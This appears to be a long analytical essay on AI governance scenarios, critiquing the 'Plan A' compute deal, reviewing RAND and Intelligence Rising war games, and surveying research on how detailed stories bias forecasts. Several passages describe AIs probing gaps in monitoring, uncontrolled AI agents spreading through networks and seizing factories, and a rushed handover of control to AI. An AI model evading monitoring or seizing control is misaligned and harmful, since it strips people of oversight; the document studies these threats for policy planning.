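Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Multiplying by this figure as well would be a mistake, because some of the catastrophes presumably happen after the deal has collapsed. If 48% of deals fail and 15% of all deals end in catastrophe, then at most about 31% of failed deals can end in catastrophe, even if successful ones never do.

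That is a fairly optimistic view of failure from someone who thinks AIs would more likely than not turn against humans under current conditions. It could be right if most failures are mild, or if several years of delay have produced good alignment research. But the figures seem to come from separate estimates and may be inconsistent.

### The compute that a collapse would release

Davidson's essay gives a strong reason to doubt that failed deals would be so mild. Under Plan A, the deal holds back software from about 2030, but the stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. From this, Davidson calculates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, the resulting explosion would be 25 times faster than the one the deal had prevented. In 2040 it would be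 about 600 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year could take a day.

These numbers are very sensitive to the ratio. Across Larsen's range of 3.5 to 8, the explosion would be 12 to 64 times faster in 2033 and 150 to about 4,100 times faster in 2040. One reader objected that no amount of compute can shrink a year of progress to a day, because some experiments take a week to give a result. That is probably right about the most extreme figures, but an explosion that took three weeks would still leave very little time for diplomacy.

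The timing of a failure also matters. If the risk were the same every year, a 48% chance of failure over ten years would be about 6% a year. Roughly half of the failures would then come after 2033, when the explosion would already be many times faster.

"AI 2040: Plan A" proposes mutual destruction of compute as the answer to this problem. Davidson, who had raised the problem on a draft, doubts that it would work. The other country would have to detect the cheating within days, perhaps while millions of expert-level AIs are looking for gaps in the monitoring. It would then have to destroy the data centres before the cheating country could copy its model weights elsewhere or send troops to defend the buildings. This is even harder with more than two powers. If some European data centres are within China's reach and others within America's, the United States can't stop a European project without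 China's help.

Davidson is most concerned that leaders wouldn't carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its data centres and join the race. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation holds each side back, but Plan A needs each side to attack despite that fear. The losses would also have to include chip factories and robots, because otherwise the cheat could rebuild quickly, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, with much less at stake.

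One of his suggested remedies is to let highly reliable AIs bomb the data centres without asking a human. A president's hesitation then could not prevent the strike, but people would have to trust AIs with a decision to attack another power during a slowdown meant to establish whether AIs can be trusted.

Davidson's main alternative is to limit compute first and let software improve slowly. There would be less to release if the deal broke down. Countries could also add compute later if they wanted to, whereas nobody would willingly destroy existing chip factories. One drawback is that large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to keep safe than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't read. Another is that software is more likely to leak to secret projects. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, though he leans towards starting with software.

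Larsen, one of the authors, proposes a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute and says it would be easier to enforce. A comment on the launch post ranks a similar version among about five plans that can compete with the published one.

Davidson could make his calculation because the supplements gave yearly growth rates for compute. A vague call for a "verified pause" could have the same flaw without anyone being able to say how bad it was.

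### Whether the two governments could agree

Friedman thinks the authors mistake a shared interest for a bargain both sides would keep. Washington and Beijing might both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who inspects military-linked sites. Under Plan A, China gets access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a position near the frontier. Those terms would attract Beijing but could be unacceptable to Washington for the same reason, while a deal that preserved a large American lead could be unacceptable to Beijing.

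Davidson worries about the same transfer. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. If both sides carried out the destruction, each would have to rely on chips in storage, and the American advantage would return to about ten to one. If the deal collapsed without the destruction, China would start the new race much stronger than it is today. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

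The project answers in *Our response to Séb Krier* that the present situation is terrible for China, and that Chinese leaders will realise this as AI improves and America stays ahead. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory. Even leaders who fully understood the danger might prefer weaker AI under the Party's control to stronger AI that foreigners could inspect.

Another critic doubted that China would feel so threatened, putting the American lead at perhaps eight months and listing many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity. One of the authors accepted that the argument that China would want a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realise that a lead of a few months could be decisive, though the United States might then be more eager for one.

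Friedman's other objection is that Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. He argues that state capacity is specific to particular tasks. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits, while the United States has strong legal institutions but can't direct its companies quickly. An American president can't reorganise the industry alone, because the data centres are private property, Congress controls the money, courts decide property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

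*Our response* contains a partial reply, although it was written to Krier, who had objected that the plan gave governments too much power. A president can already use the Defense Production Act against a company or block a model's release with export controls. But the power to coerce one company does little to help count nearly all the world's AI compute for a decade. A commenter added that a president uses up political capital by exercising such powers, and that the government might lose in court.

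Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centres and concessions that either side could reverse. This is a more familiar way to build an arms agreement, and each step would test whether the parties keep their word. But it may be too slow. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, which would leave little time for gradual steps. Much of the dispute about feasibility is therefore about timing, since someone who expects automation much later has little reason to prefer Plan A.

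### How the Consortium makes decisions

One critic argued that the deal in Plan A is incomplete. Plan A explains in detail how each power would monitor the other's compute and could destroy it, but not how the two would settle a disagreement about whether a new training method is too dangerous. In the story, the Consortium decides by something like a majority of nations weighted by their bargaining power, which the critic saw as ordinary power politics with better information. International agreements usually give their members a procedure for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization does for trade, so that the stronger side doesn't simply win each time.

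The Consortium nevertheless makes good decisions in the story. It decides that publicly released AIs should be bad at AI research, applies checks to the robot workforce, and pauses when it should. Nothing in the rules explains why it gets these decisions right, so this is one of the clearest cases of a scenario assuming competence. Under the authors' rule, the decisions should be predictions because they come after adoption, but the critic couldn't tell whether they were predictions or hopes.

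An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to specify and thought its choice was best. He or she invited anyone with a better design to propose it, and said that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present situation. The critic answered that the looseness itself would deter governments, because they would be giving a rival the power to cripple their economy, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the evidence of an intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

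Kokotajlo's interview suggests how he imagines the missing half. He compares it to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff were in constant contact about who would do what, even though their countries didn't trust each other. Under Plan A, hundreds of officials on each side would do the same. The comparison helps in picturing the daily work, but the wartime alliance had an obvious common enemy and broke down within a few years of defeating it, while Plan A has to last eleven years.

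The same critic found a similar gap in the privacy rules. Inspectors could read most of what passes through the world's AI systems, and customers would have guaranteed privacy on only a very small amount of compute. The threat of destruction is meant to stop a country from leaving the compute deal, but nothing comparable stops it from quietly dropping its privacy promises. An author conceded that the powers could start with Plan A and then move to a more authoritarian version, and asked whether other plans had the same problem. They may well, but a plan with fewer taps on data centres would give a government less to misuse.

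### Officials who explain the evidence away

Even if the monitoring works, someone has to decide whether a discrepancy in the compute records is an accounting error or a secret project. One essay on Plan A argues that this judgement is the plan's weakest point, and takes most of its evidence from the authors' own account of how the deal could decline. In those imagined failures, the monitoring usually works, but regulators defer too much to the companies, or officials approve a system because they want their own programme to have succeeded. In another, a leader decides to scale ahead and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

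The essay accepts that the threat of destruction could deter deliberate cheating. But it has no effect on an official who sincerely believes an alarm is false. The essay proposes a code of conduct for such people, with commitments to tell the truth and repair harm. This seems a weak remedy, because an official who explains away an alarm usually thinks they are being truthful.

Transparency may be a better answer. *Our response to Séb Krier* points out that all the evidence behind a ban on a training method would be public, so anyone could check the regulators' work. An outside researcher has less incentive than a minister to believe that everything is fine. Krier doubted that the public would be able to see what Chinese regulators were doing. Even in the United States, publishing the evidence doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

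It is also unclear how essential the transparency is. Transparency is one of the plan's four principles, meant to help other countries catch up and to protect the public against abuses of power. Yet one author told a commenter that total research transparency isn't essential to Plan A and that laxer versions would fit. With less transparency, the slowdown might still work, but the checks on officials would be weaker and China might have less reason to join.

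### Selective optimism

The AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticise drafts of *AI 2040* and then asked for the remaining objections to be published at launch. The consultant called the result an optimistic forecast, somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation. The format can show how the details of a good future might fit together, but readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included only for realism.

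The handover to AI is the clearest example. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and the AIs take over in 2040. The consultant wanted a far slower handover, because most people couldn't understand and consent to such a change in two years. The authors might agree and think that nothing slower is feasible, but the story doesn't show whether they do. The consultant had also advised them to remove every date after the deal, but the title still includes 2040.

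Krier made a similar complaint about scenarios in general, and the project partly accepted it. *Our response* says that the authors wish they had separated description from recommendation better, and that they wrote the supplement on assumptions partly for this reason. They still defend the format because, while writing, they often found that an idea they liked was inconsistent with another part of the story and had to choose between them. They think most AI policy papers avoid such choices by making no real claims about the future. The reply also concedes that the proposed tax on AI persuasion isn't a good solution. Some readers thought the reply was too quick to call disagreements misrepresentations.

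The consultant's second objection was that the authors had built everything around a race with China and neglected politics at home. The consultant argued that, long before superintelligence, AI could make Republicans, Democrats and the Chinese Communist Party fear their domestic rivals, and make both countries more cautious. A treaty would also be sturdier if it rested on laws that each country had already passed. The third objection was that the authors were too quick to expect explosive progress, when AI's effects on the world had so far lagged well behind its test scores. Kokotajlo rejected this objection, citing his forecasting record and the growing use of AI in AI research.

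The objection about domestic politics seems to have had more effect. By the end of July, less than three weeks after the launch, Kokotajlo was saying that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He added that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Larsen lists a domestic-first Plan A among the scenarios that someone should write, and notes that it resembles the consultant's proposal.

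The list also includes a regulator that companies won't capture and that existing powers would have a reason to support, when Larsen expects industry to apply tens of trillions of dollars of economic pressure. Although the United States makes only good choices in the scenario, Larsen says the team is especially uncertain about American governance because it is a social and political question outside their main expertise.

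## What role-play exercises show about plans under pressure

Scenario writers who are unsure how a government would behave can ask people who have worked in one to act it out. The AI Futures Project used games this way while drafting *AI 2027*. Two larger programmes have published accounts of their games. RAND's Day After AGI exercises put officials and analysts through a sudden crisis, while Intelligence Rising, a game developed mainly by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, takes players through a race to advanced AI. Players in both had trouble carrying out their decisions, though a careful writer might have foreseen these problems without a game.

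### How an exercise runs

An exercise on the licensing law might have five roles: the minister, the head of the twelve-person agency, the company's lawyer, the energy regulator and a finance official. Each player gets a page on what their character wants and is allowed to do. The facilitator then starts the exercise by reading out the inspector's report on the split training run.

The players have forty minutes for their first move. The minister tells the agency head to stop the run. The agency head asks what power she has to do that, because the law lets her refuse a licence but doesn't cover companies that never applied for one. When the time is up, the facilitator gives them new information, which organisers call an inject. The run will finish in nine days, and the company has asked a court to block the inspection. The players then have another forty minutes.

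Somebody also has to decide whether the players' actions succeed, a task organisers call adjudication. The facilitator can make a ruling, compare the resources each side has committed, or leave the decision to a separate group of umpires, known as a white cell. In the debrief, the players drop their roles and discuss what went wrong and what they would have needed a year earlier.

Shorter exercises often skip adjudication. The facilitator asks for decisions and reasons, then reads out the next instalment of the scenario, which the organisers wrote in advance. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, call these decision games and recommend them for collecting data quickly. The drawback is that players never find out whether their decisions would have worked.

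### Acting a role and thinking about it

The best evidence that role-play improves forecasts comes from older experiments unrelated to AI. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, compared ways of predicting the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Students using their own judgement got 32% of their forecasts right, and game theorists got 31%. When groups of people played the parties and interacted with one another, 62% of the resulting forecasts were right.

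In later experiments, people did something closer to what a scenario writer does. They thought hard about each party's role in nine conflicts without acting it out, and their predictions became only slightly more accurate. Groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. The interaction plausibly explains the difference, because a writer who invents both the minister and the company's lawyer already knows what each will do, so neither can surprise the other.

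These percentages are uncertain because Green's 105 role-play forecasts covered only eight conflicts, and the advantage could be smaller or larger in a different eight. The experiments also tested whether players would reach the same decision as the real parties, not whether anyone carried it out. They therefore give better support for using an exercise to choose what happens at a branch point than for using one to test whether an agency can do its job.

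### RAND's rogue AI crisis

RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* says that RAND used its "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to a cyber crisis. RAND has now adapted the format to AI. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine AI scenarios over the previous year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

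*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a role-play exercise, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a security crisis. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run took two hours and required no preparation.

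In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. An expert briefs the players, who then advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack. The second turn is set a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls and whose goals are unknown. They have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories. The players advise the president again, then look back at their first decisions.

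The most important thing the players didn't know was who was attacking. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall a move against Taiwan, but if an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation, so some players looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications.

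All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but found that the government had no good way to do it. Players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether anyone could switch off only those, or how to coordinate with the companies that made and ran them. Some of those companies could be abroad, since many of the robots might be imported. The government would also have to rely on the owners of the affected networks to find out what the AI was doing. For a list of infrastructure to protect, players fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, but they still needed to know what to unplug first.

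They also had no prepared plan. Players said the United States hadn't done the thinking needed to write one, let alone built the means to carry it out. They asked for a private channel to Beijing, rules for fighting an AI and messages for the public. Two groups discussed what to ask civilians to do in those messages. Some players thought people might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, and others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed to recover.

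A scenario writer could write "the president orders a shutdown of infected systems" without working out the details. Players who have to advise the president are more likely to ask which systems to shut down and who will call the manufacturers.

Smith and colleagues turn the players' requests into seven capabilities and five playbooks that the government could consider developing, but they don't formally recommend the whole list. The players had no budget that would have forced them to choose among their requests. In two exercises, players worked backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done beforehand. When they considered fitting shutdown switches to networked products, they raised concerns about security and civil rights, and doubted that the government could work with so many manufacturers.

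RAND plans to rerun the scenario with changes. Players might start with the ability to identify an attacker quickly, or receive a finished playbook to criticise. Either change would test a plan much better than asking people what they wish they had.

### The same gaps in other crises

RAND's other scenarios have produced some of the same complaints. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players needed a way to judge both technical claims. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, but that response would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

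*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The capability they most wanted was better surveillance and early warning of biological threats.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, another developer releases an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer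 solves the problem.

The officials had no agreed threshold for calling an AI incident a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to test FlowGPT and relied on what its developer chose to share. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had made a mistake. A regulator could be captured in much the same way without any official taking a bribe.

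Players lost the time during the exercise itself, so it is stronger evidence than a list of things they wanted. In the licensing example, the minister and the agency might spend the nine days arguing about whether two half-size runs count as one. Legislators could prevent that argument with a clause in the law.

The design of the exercises made some of the other findings almost inevitable. Shamir and colleagues' scenario made the government a backer of FlowGPT, so a conflict of interest was bound to come up. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity and asked players how they would handle the uncertainty, so it isn't surprising that players wanted a faster way to identify attackers.

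One run of Robot Insurgency produced a less predictable result. Its players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another way to contact companies and allies. All four groups had recommended responses that required large-scale coordination, but only this one seems to have noticed the communication problem. A writer working alone could easily have missed it too.

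### A game with companies at the table

All the players in Robot Insurgency represented the American government, so when they decided to work with AI companies or open a channel to China, no player could refuse on behalf of the companies or China.

The role-play game Intelligence Rising includes some of those outsiders. It usually has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described an early version that they had tried at more than 30 events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues then studied 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalling almost 200 hours.

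On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research. A policy action can be almost anything the players think of, from a treaty to a cyberattack. All the teams commit at the same time, without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep their actions secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.

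The game represents AI progress with a technology tree, a diagram in which each advance makes others possible. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers AIs that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New uses of AI along the way produce "concerns", or harms that players can try to reduce. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all the teams can lose together.

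In role-play exercises, players often make international agreements that then come under strain. Companies usually advance faster than governments can plan for, and governments mostly respond to harms that have already appeared. Even policies made in advance often come too late. Cybersecurity matters a great deal, and an unexpected crisis can change the course of a game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they built part of this pattern into the rules, designing the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. The games therefore can't establish that real governments would fall behind. They suggest that people playing governments rarely break the pattern, even when the rules allow it and the pattern has already repeated several times.

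But most of those people probably weren't officials. Among the games the researchers classify by type of group, 7 were for think tanks or NGOs, 7 for university courses, 6 for other training courses, 6 for student groups and 4 for AI companies. No category covers governments, although 3 games are listed as "other". A student playing the president may be slow to regulate because she doesn't know what a president can do, rather than because of an obstacle a real president may face, such as Congress refusing to pass the budget.

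The designers also wanted the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. One lesson they draw from it is that governments need to take those risks more seriously. They may be right, but this belief was one of their reasons for making the game, so the game is weak evidence for it.

### Players and facilitators

Groups mostly heard about Intelligence Rising by word of mouth, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be well informed and concerned about AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked or were training to work in AI development or governance. Such players probably make the games more realistic about technology, but they may make them less realistic about politics, since people who already worry about AI might agree to a treaty sooner than their governments would.

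RAND invited officials from a wide range of agencies, but it too drew partly on people already interested in AI. Of up to 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the same run. In another run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised some of the issues but not which groups, so readers can't tell whether experienced officials noticed different problems from junior analysts.

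With so few runs, a serious problem may never come up. If one group in ten would notice a certain flaw, there is a 66% chance that four independent groups will all miss it, and a 35% chance that ten will. Running the exercise more often helps, especially with different kinds of players. But the number of groups that raise a problem mainly indicates how easy it is to notice. Compromised communications came up in one of four runs, but that doesn't mean they have a 25% chance of occurring in a real crisis.

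Adjudication adds another source of error. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes handled the same kind of action differently, including a government's attempt to nationalise a company. They also differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI was safe, which can determine how a game ends. A facilitator who lets a nationalisation succeed has less time to think about the decision but makes much the same assumption as *AI 2027*, in which the president faces no lawsuits.

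Those three facilitators also created the game, co-wrote the study and regularly exchanged lessons, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and presumably relied heavily on memory for many of the others. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present the study as the facilitators' reflections.

### Slow failures and absent officials

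A two-hour exercise is best at finding failures that appear quickly. A minister may try to use a power that doesn't exist, two agencies may each assume the other is in charge, or the plan may depend on a list nobody has made.

Role-play is much worse at finding gradual decay in how a plan is carried out. A facilitator could jump ahead five years and announce that the licensing inspectors have stopped visiting data centres, but then the facilitator would have invented the failure, and the players could only react to it. Intelligence Rising covers a longer period, but a government team gets two policy actions a turn and has little reason to use one on an inspectorate it set up three turns earlier unless the facilitator says something is wrong.

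People who aren't represented in an exercise can also ruin a plan. A game for cabinet members would have had no roles for the ordinary offices that slowed the Oakland project or the Chinese local officials who disabled pollution monitors. Organisers can add such roles only if they already suspect that these people matter, and a writer who suspected the same could include them in a written scenario.

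Inviting the people who would carry out the plan solves part of this problem. An inspector who has tried to read a company's server logs can tell the minister during the first move that the agency needs someone who understands them.

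## How a detailed story changes judgement

People who have acted out a crisis, or read a good scenario about one, can picture one course of events much more clearly than the alternatives. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how this affects people's sense of what is likely, and much of what they found should worry scenario writers. Each detail a writer adds makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true.

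### The arithmetic of detail

The ten-step licensing scenario described earlier had only about an 11% chance of happening in full, although each step had an 80% chance. If each step had a 90% chance, the full scenario would have about a 35% chance. Each step would need about a 93% chance for the full scenario to be as likely as not.

A story's main idea can still be plausible when its exact path is unlikely. Suppose a story describes an employee of an AI company who copies a model's weights in March and sells them to a foreign government. That exact story might have a 1% chance, but the thief could instead be a contractor or a hacker, and the theft could happen in June. If there are 40 such stories, each with a 1% chance, and at most one can happen, the chance that a foreign government buys the weights is 40%.

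Some steps also matter more than others. If a conclusion depends on three of a story's ten steps, and each of those three has an 80% chance, the conclusion has a 51% chance whatever happens in the other seven. A writer who relies on this defence has to say which steps matter, as Larsen tried to do for Plan A, and can't assume that other routes to the same outcome exist.

### Added causes make outcomes seem likelier

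Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 245 Canadian students to estimate the chances of events in the coming year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. An earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood, so the second event can't be more likely than the first. But the average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

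They repeated the test with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14% on average. The other group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22%, compared with 0.36% when the question added a dramatic rise in prices.

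No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. Arguably, the mention of Poland usefully reminded the second group of a route to a crisis that the first group had overlooked. If so, the first group made the mistake, and the scenario helped its readers.

This explanation doesn't work for the tests in which people compared both statements directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second. Doctors made the same kind of error 91% of the time on average when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood.

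Adding a motive can have the same effect as adding a cause. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked the possible conclusions of the investigation by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, although this version can't be more likely, since it excludes killings for any other motive.

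Scenario writers constantly supply motives, and the AI Futures Project's equilibrium question encourages them to. "The minister delays the inspection because the company is building a factory in her constituency" is easier to believe than "the minister delays the inspection", even though it is less likely to be true.

Different wording can reduce the error. In another version of the health survey, students estimated percentages, and 65% of them gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When students instead estimated how many out of 100 men fit each description, 25% made this mistake, and the rate was 11% among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55. These figures suggest that such wording greatly reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it, though the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that it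 makes the bias disappear. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

A scenario writer could use the same method by asking readers in how many of 100 possible futures the licensing agency opens on time, and in how many it opens on time with enough engineers. The method may work less well here because nobody can count futures as they can count men in a survey.

### Imagining one outcome, then several

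Imagining an event may make it seem more likely, even without a causal explanation. In earlier studies, people who explained how a hypothetical event might come about then thought it more likely, perhaps because of the causal links they had just invented. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining the event was enough. Before the 1976 American election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning.

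Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, list five other studies with similar results. In their own experiment, the effect reversed when a disease's symptoms were hard to picture, so people who tried to imagine catching it thought they were less likely to catch it.

Scenario consultants often recommend imagining several futures to avoid fixating on one. Philip Tetlock tested this for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), his book on political forecasting, and found that it produced a different error, in which experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to more than 100%. Bryan Caplan's *Mind Wide Open* recounts how Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but those for Canada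 added up to 158% on average afterwards.

An expert might begin by giving the break-up of Canada a 10% chance. The expert then imagines Quebec leaving and the other provinces staying together, and after that Quebec leaving and Alberta drifting towards the United States. Each story seems to deserve a few per cent, and the expert forgets to subtract the same amount from the chance that Canada stays whole.

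The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their estimates for things that didn't happen. Specialists in the subject who were "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded forecasters, were the worst affected. The "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, dismissed the odder stories and did better.

Canada stayed together, and an exercise that makes every kind of change seem likelier will forecast badly when little changes. It might do better in a field that moves as fast as AI. But probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, and anyone who reads a set of five scenarios without probabilities, like the Centre for Future Generations' set, risks making the same error. Scaling the total back to 100% would turn a 40% estimate into about 25%, but it wouldn't correct the estimates if the set described some futures in detail and barely mentioned others.

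Tetlock later helped test a fix in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), which randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but warned them against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

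Forecasters with scenario training were modestly more accurate than untrained ones, and those with probability training did slightly better still. Among people working alone, the average error in a question's first week was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 to 2. The organisers kept only the probability course for the second year. Questions stayed open for about three months on average, so these results are weak evidence about stories that cover ten years.

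### Scenarios and confidence

Paul Schoemaker thought planners could use one bias to correct another. People usually give too narrow a range when they estimate an uncertain quantity, and a vivid story about an extreme outcome may persuade them to widen it. In Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios. But in a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group in their long-range forecasts of matters such as the murder rate in Chicago.

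In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues point out that Schoemaker had no control group and his students knew more about what they were estimating. They then tried scenarios on people who plan and use American transport. At a port, experts judged 15 possible investments before the workshop, after a morning spent on one scenario, and again after hearing about all of them. Average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%, although more than two thirds of the individual judgements had changed.

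The morning session had a clearer effect. When experts changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable to it 63% of the time if it was useful in their scenario, and 31% of the time if it was wasteful. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed their judgements about half as often as the others.

At a federal agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing in 13 kinds of infrastructure. After they used several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

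Phadnis and colleagues couldn't include a control group either, because the agencies wanted to use the results, so some of the change may have come simply from a day of discussion. Even so, the study is some of the best evidence for testing a policy in more than one future, because experts assessing real investments came to favour those that suited the single scenario they had used.

### Stories about AI and other distant risks

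Stories about AI don't seem to change experts' beliefs much. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work in AI and randomly gave them one of four readings. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid progress towards superintelligence, and another was an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention extinction. None of the readings changed beliefs significantly. One participant, asked what was least convincing about their text, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people completed this part, or about 22 per reading, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect.

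The dates in a scenario may matter less than its writers expect. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told some that experts expected AI to replace many jobs by 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. The passages were short, and a full story might have more effect.

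Readers seem to respond more when the story is about them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that suggests the next few words as people write about their own lives in a possible future. In one experiment, people imagined waiting 14 months for a medical appointment because of cuts to science funding. In another, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with people who read a fixed story written by experts, participants felt the risk was closer to their own lives, by 0.36 standard deviations for the medical wait and 0.38 for the cyberattack.

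Their views on policy changed less consistently. Support for satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the fixed story, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16, and people who already knew the subject hardly changed their views. An AI scenario might therefore influence a legislator who is new to the subject much more than an official who has worked on it for years. People can also feel close to a risk without thinking it likely.

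*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) measured how people felt about a future separately from how likely they thought it was. In a randomised test with 1,654 people, some participants read a letter about climate change from a person or child in the future. Compared with a control group, they felt worse about a future without climate action and better about one with it. But they thought the future with climate action was less likely, and their estimate for the one without it didn't change significantly. So a story can make people want a policy more while making them doubt that it will happen, which is a drawback for a prescriptive scenario.

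A story may also raise expectations of something it doesn't describe. The LessWrong post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports a pilot with 42 people. About half first read a scenario in which China was about to hand its military to a self-improving AI, and decided whether to order a strike. They then rated four kinds of cooperation with China as more likely than the other group did. For example, they put the chance of mutual inspections of AI labs at 28% on average, compared with 23% in the other group. The pilot is too small to prove much, but it is a reason not to assume that frightening stories make people fatalistic.

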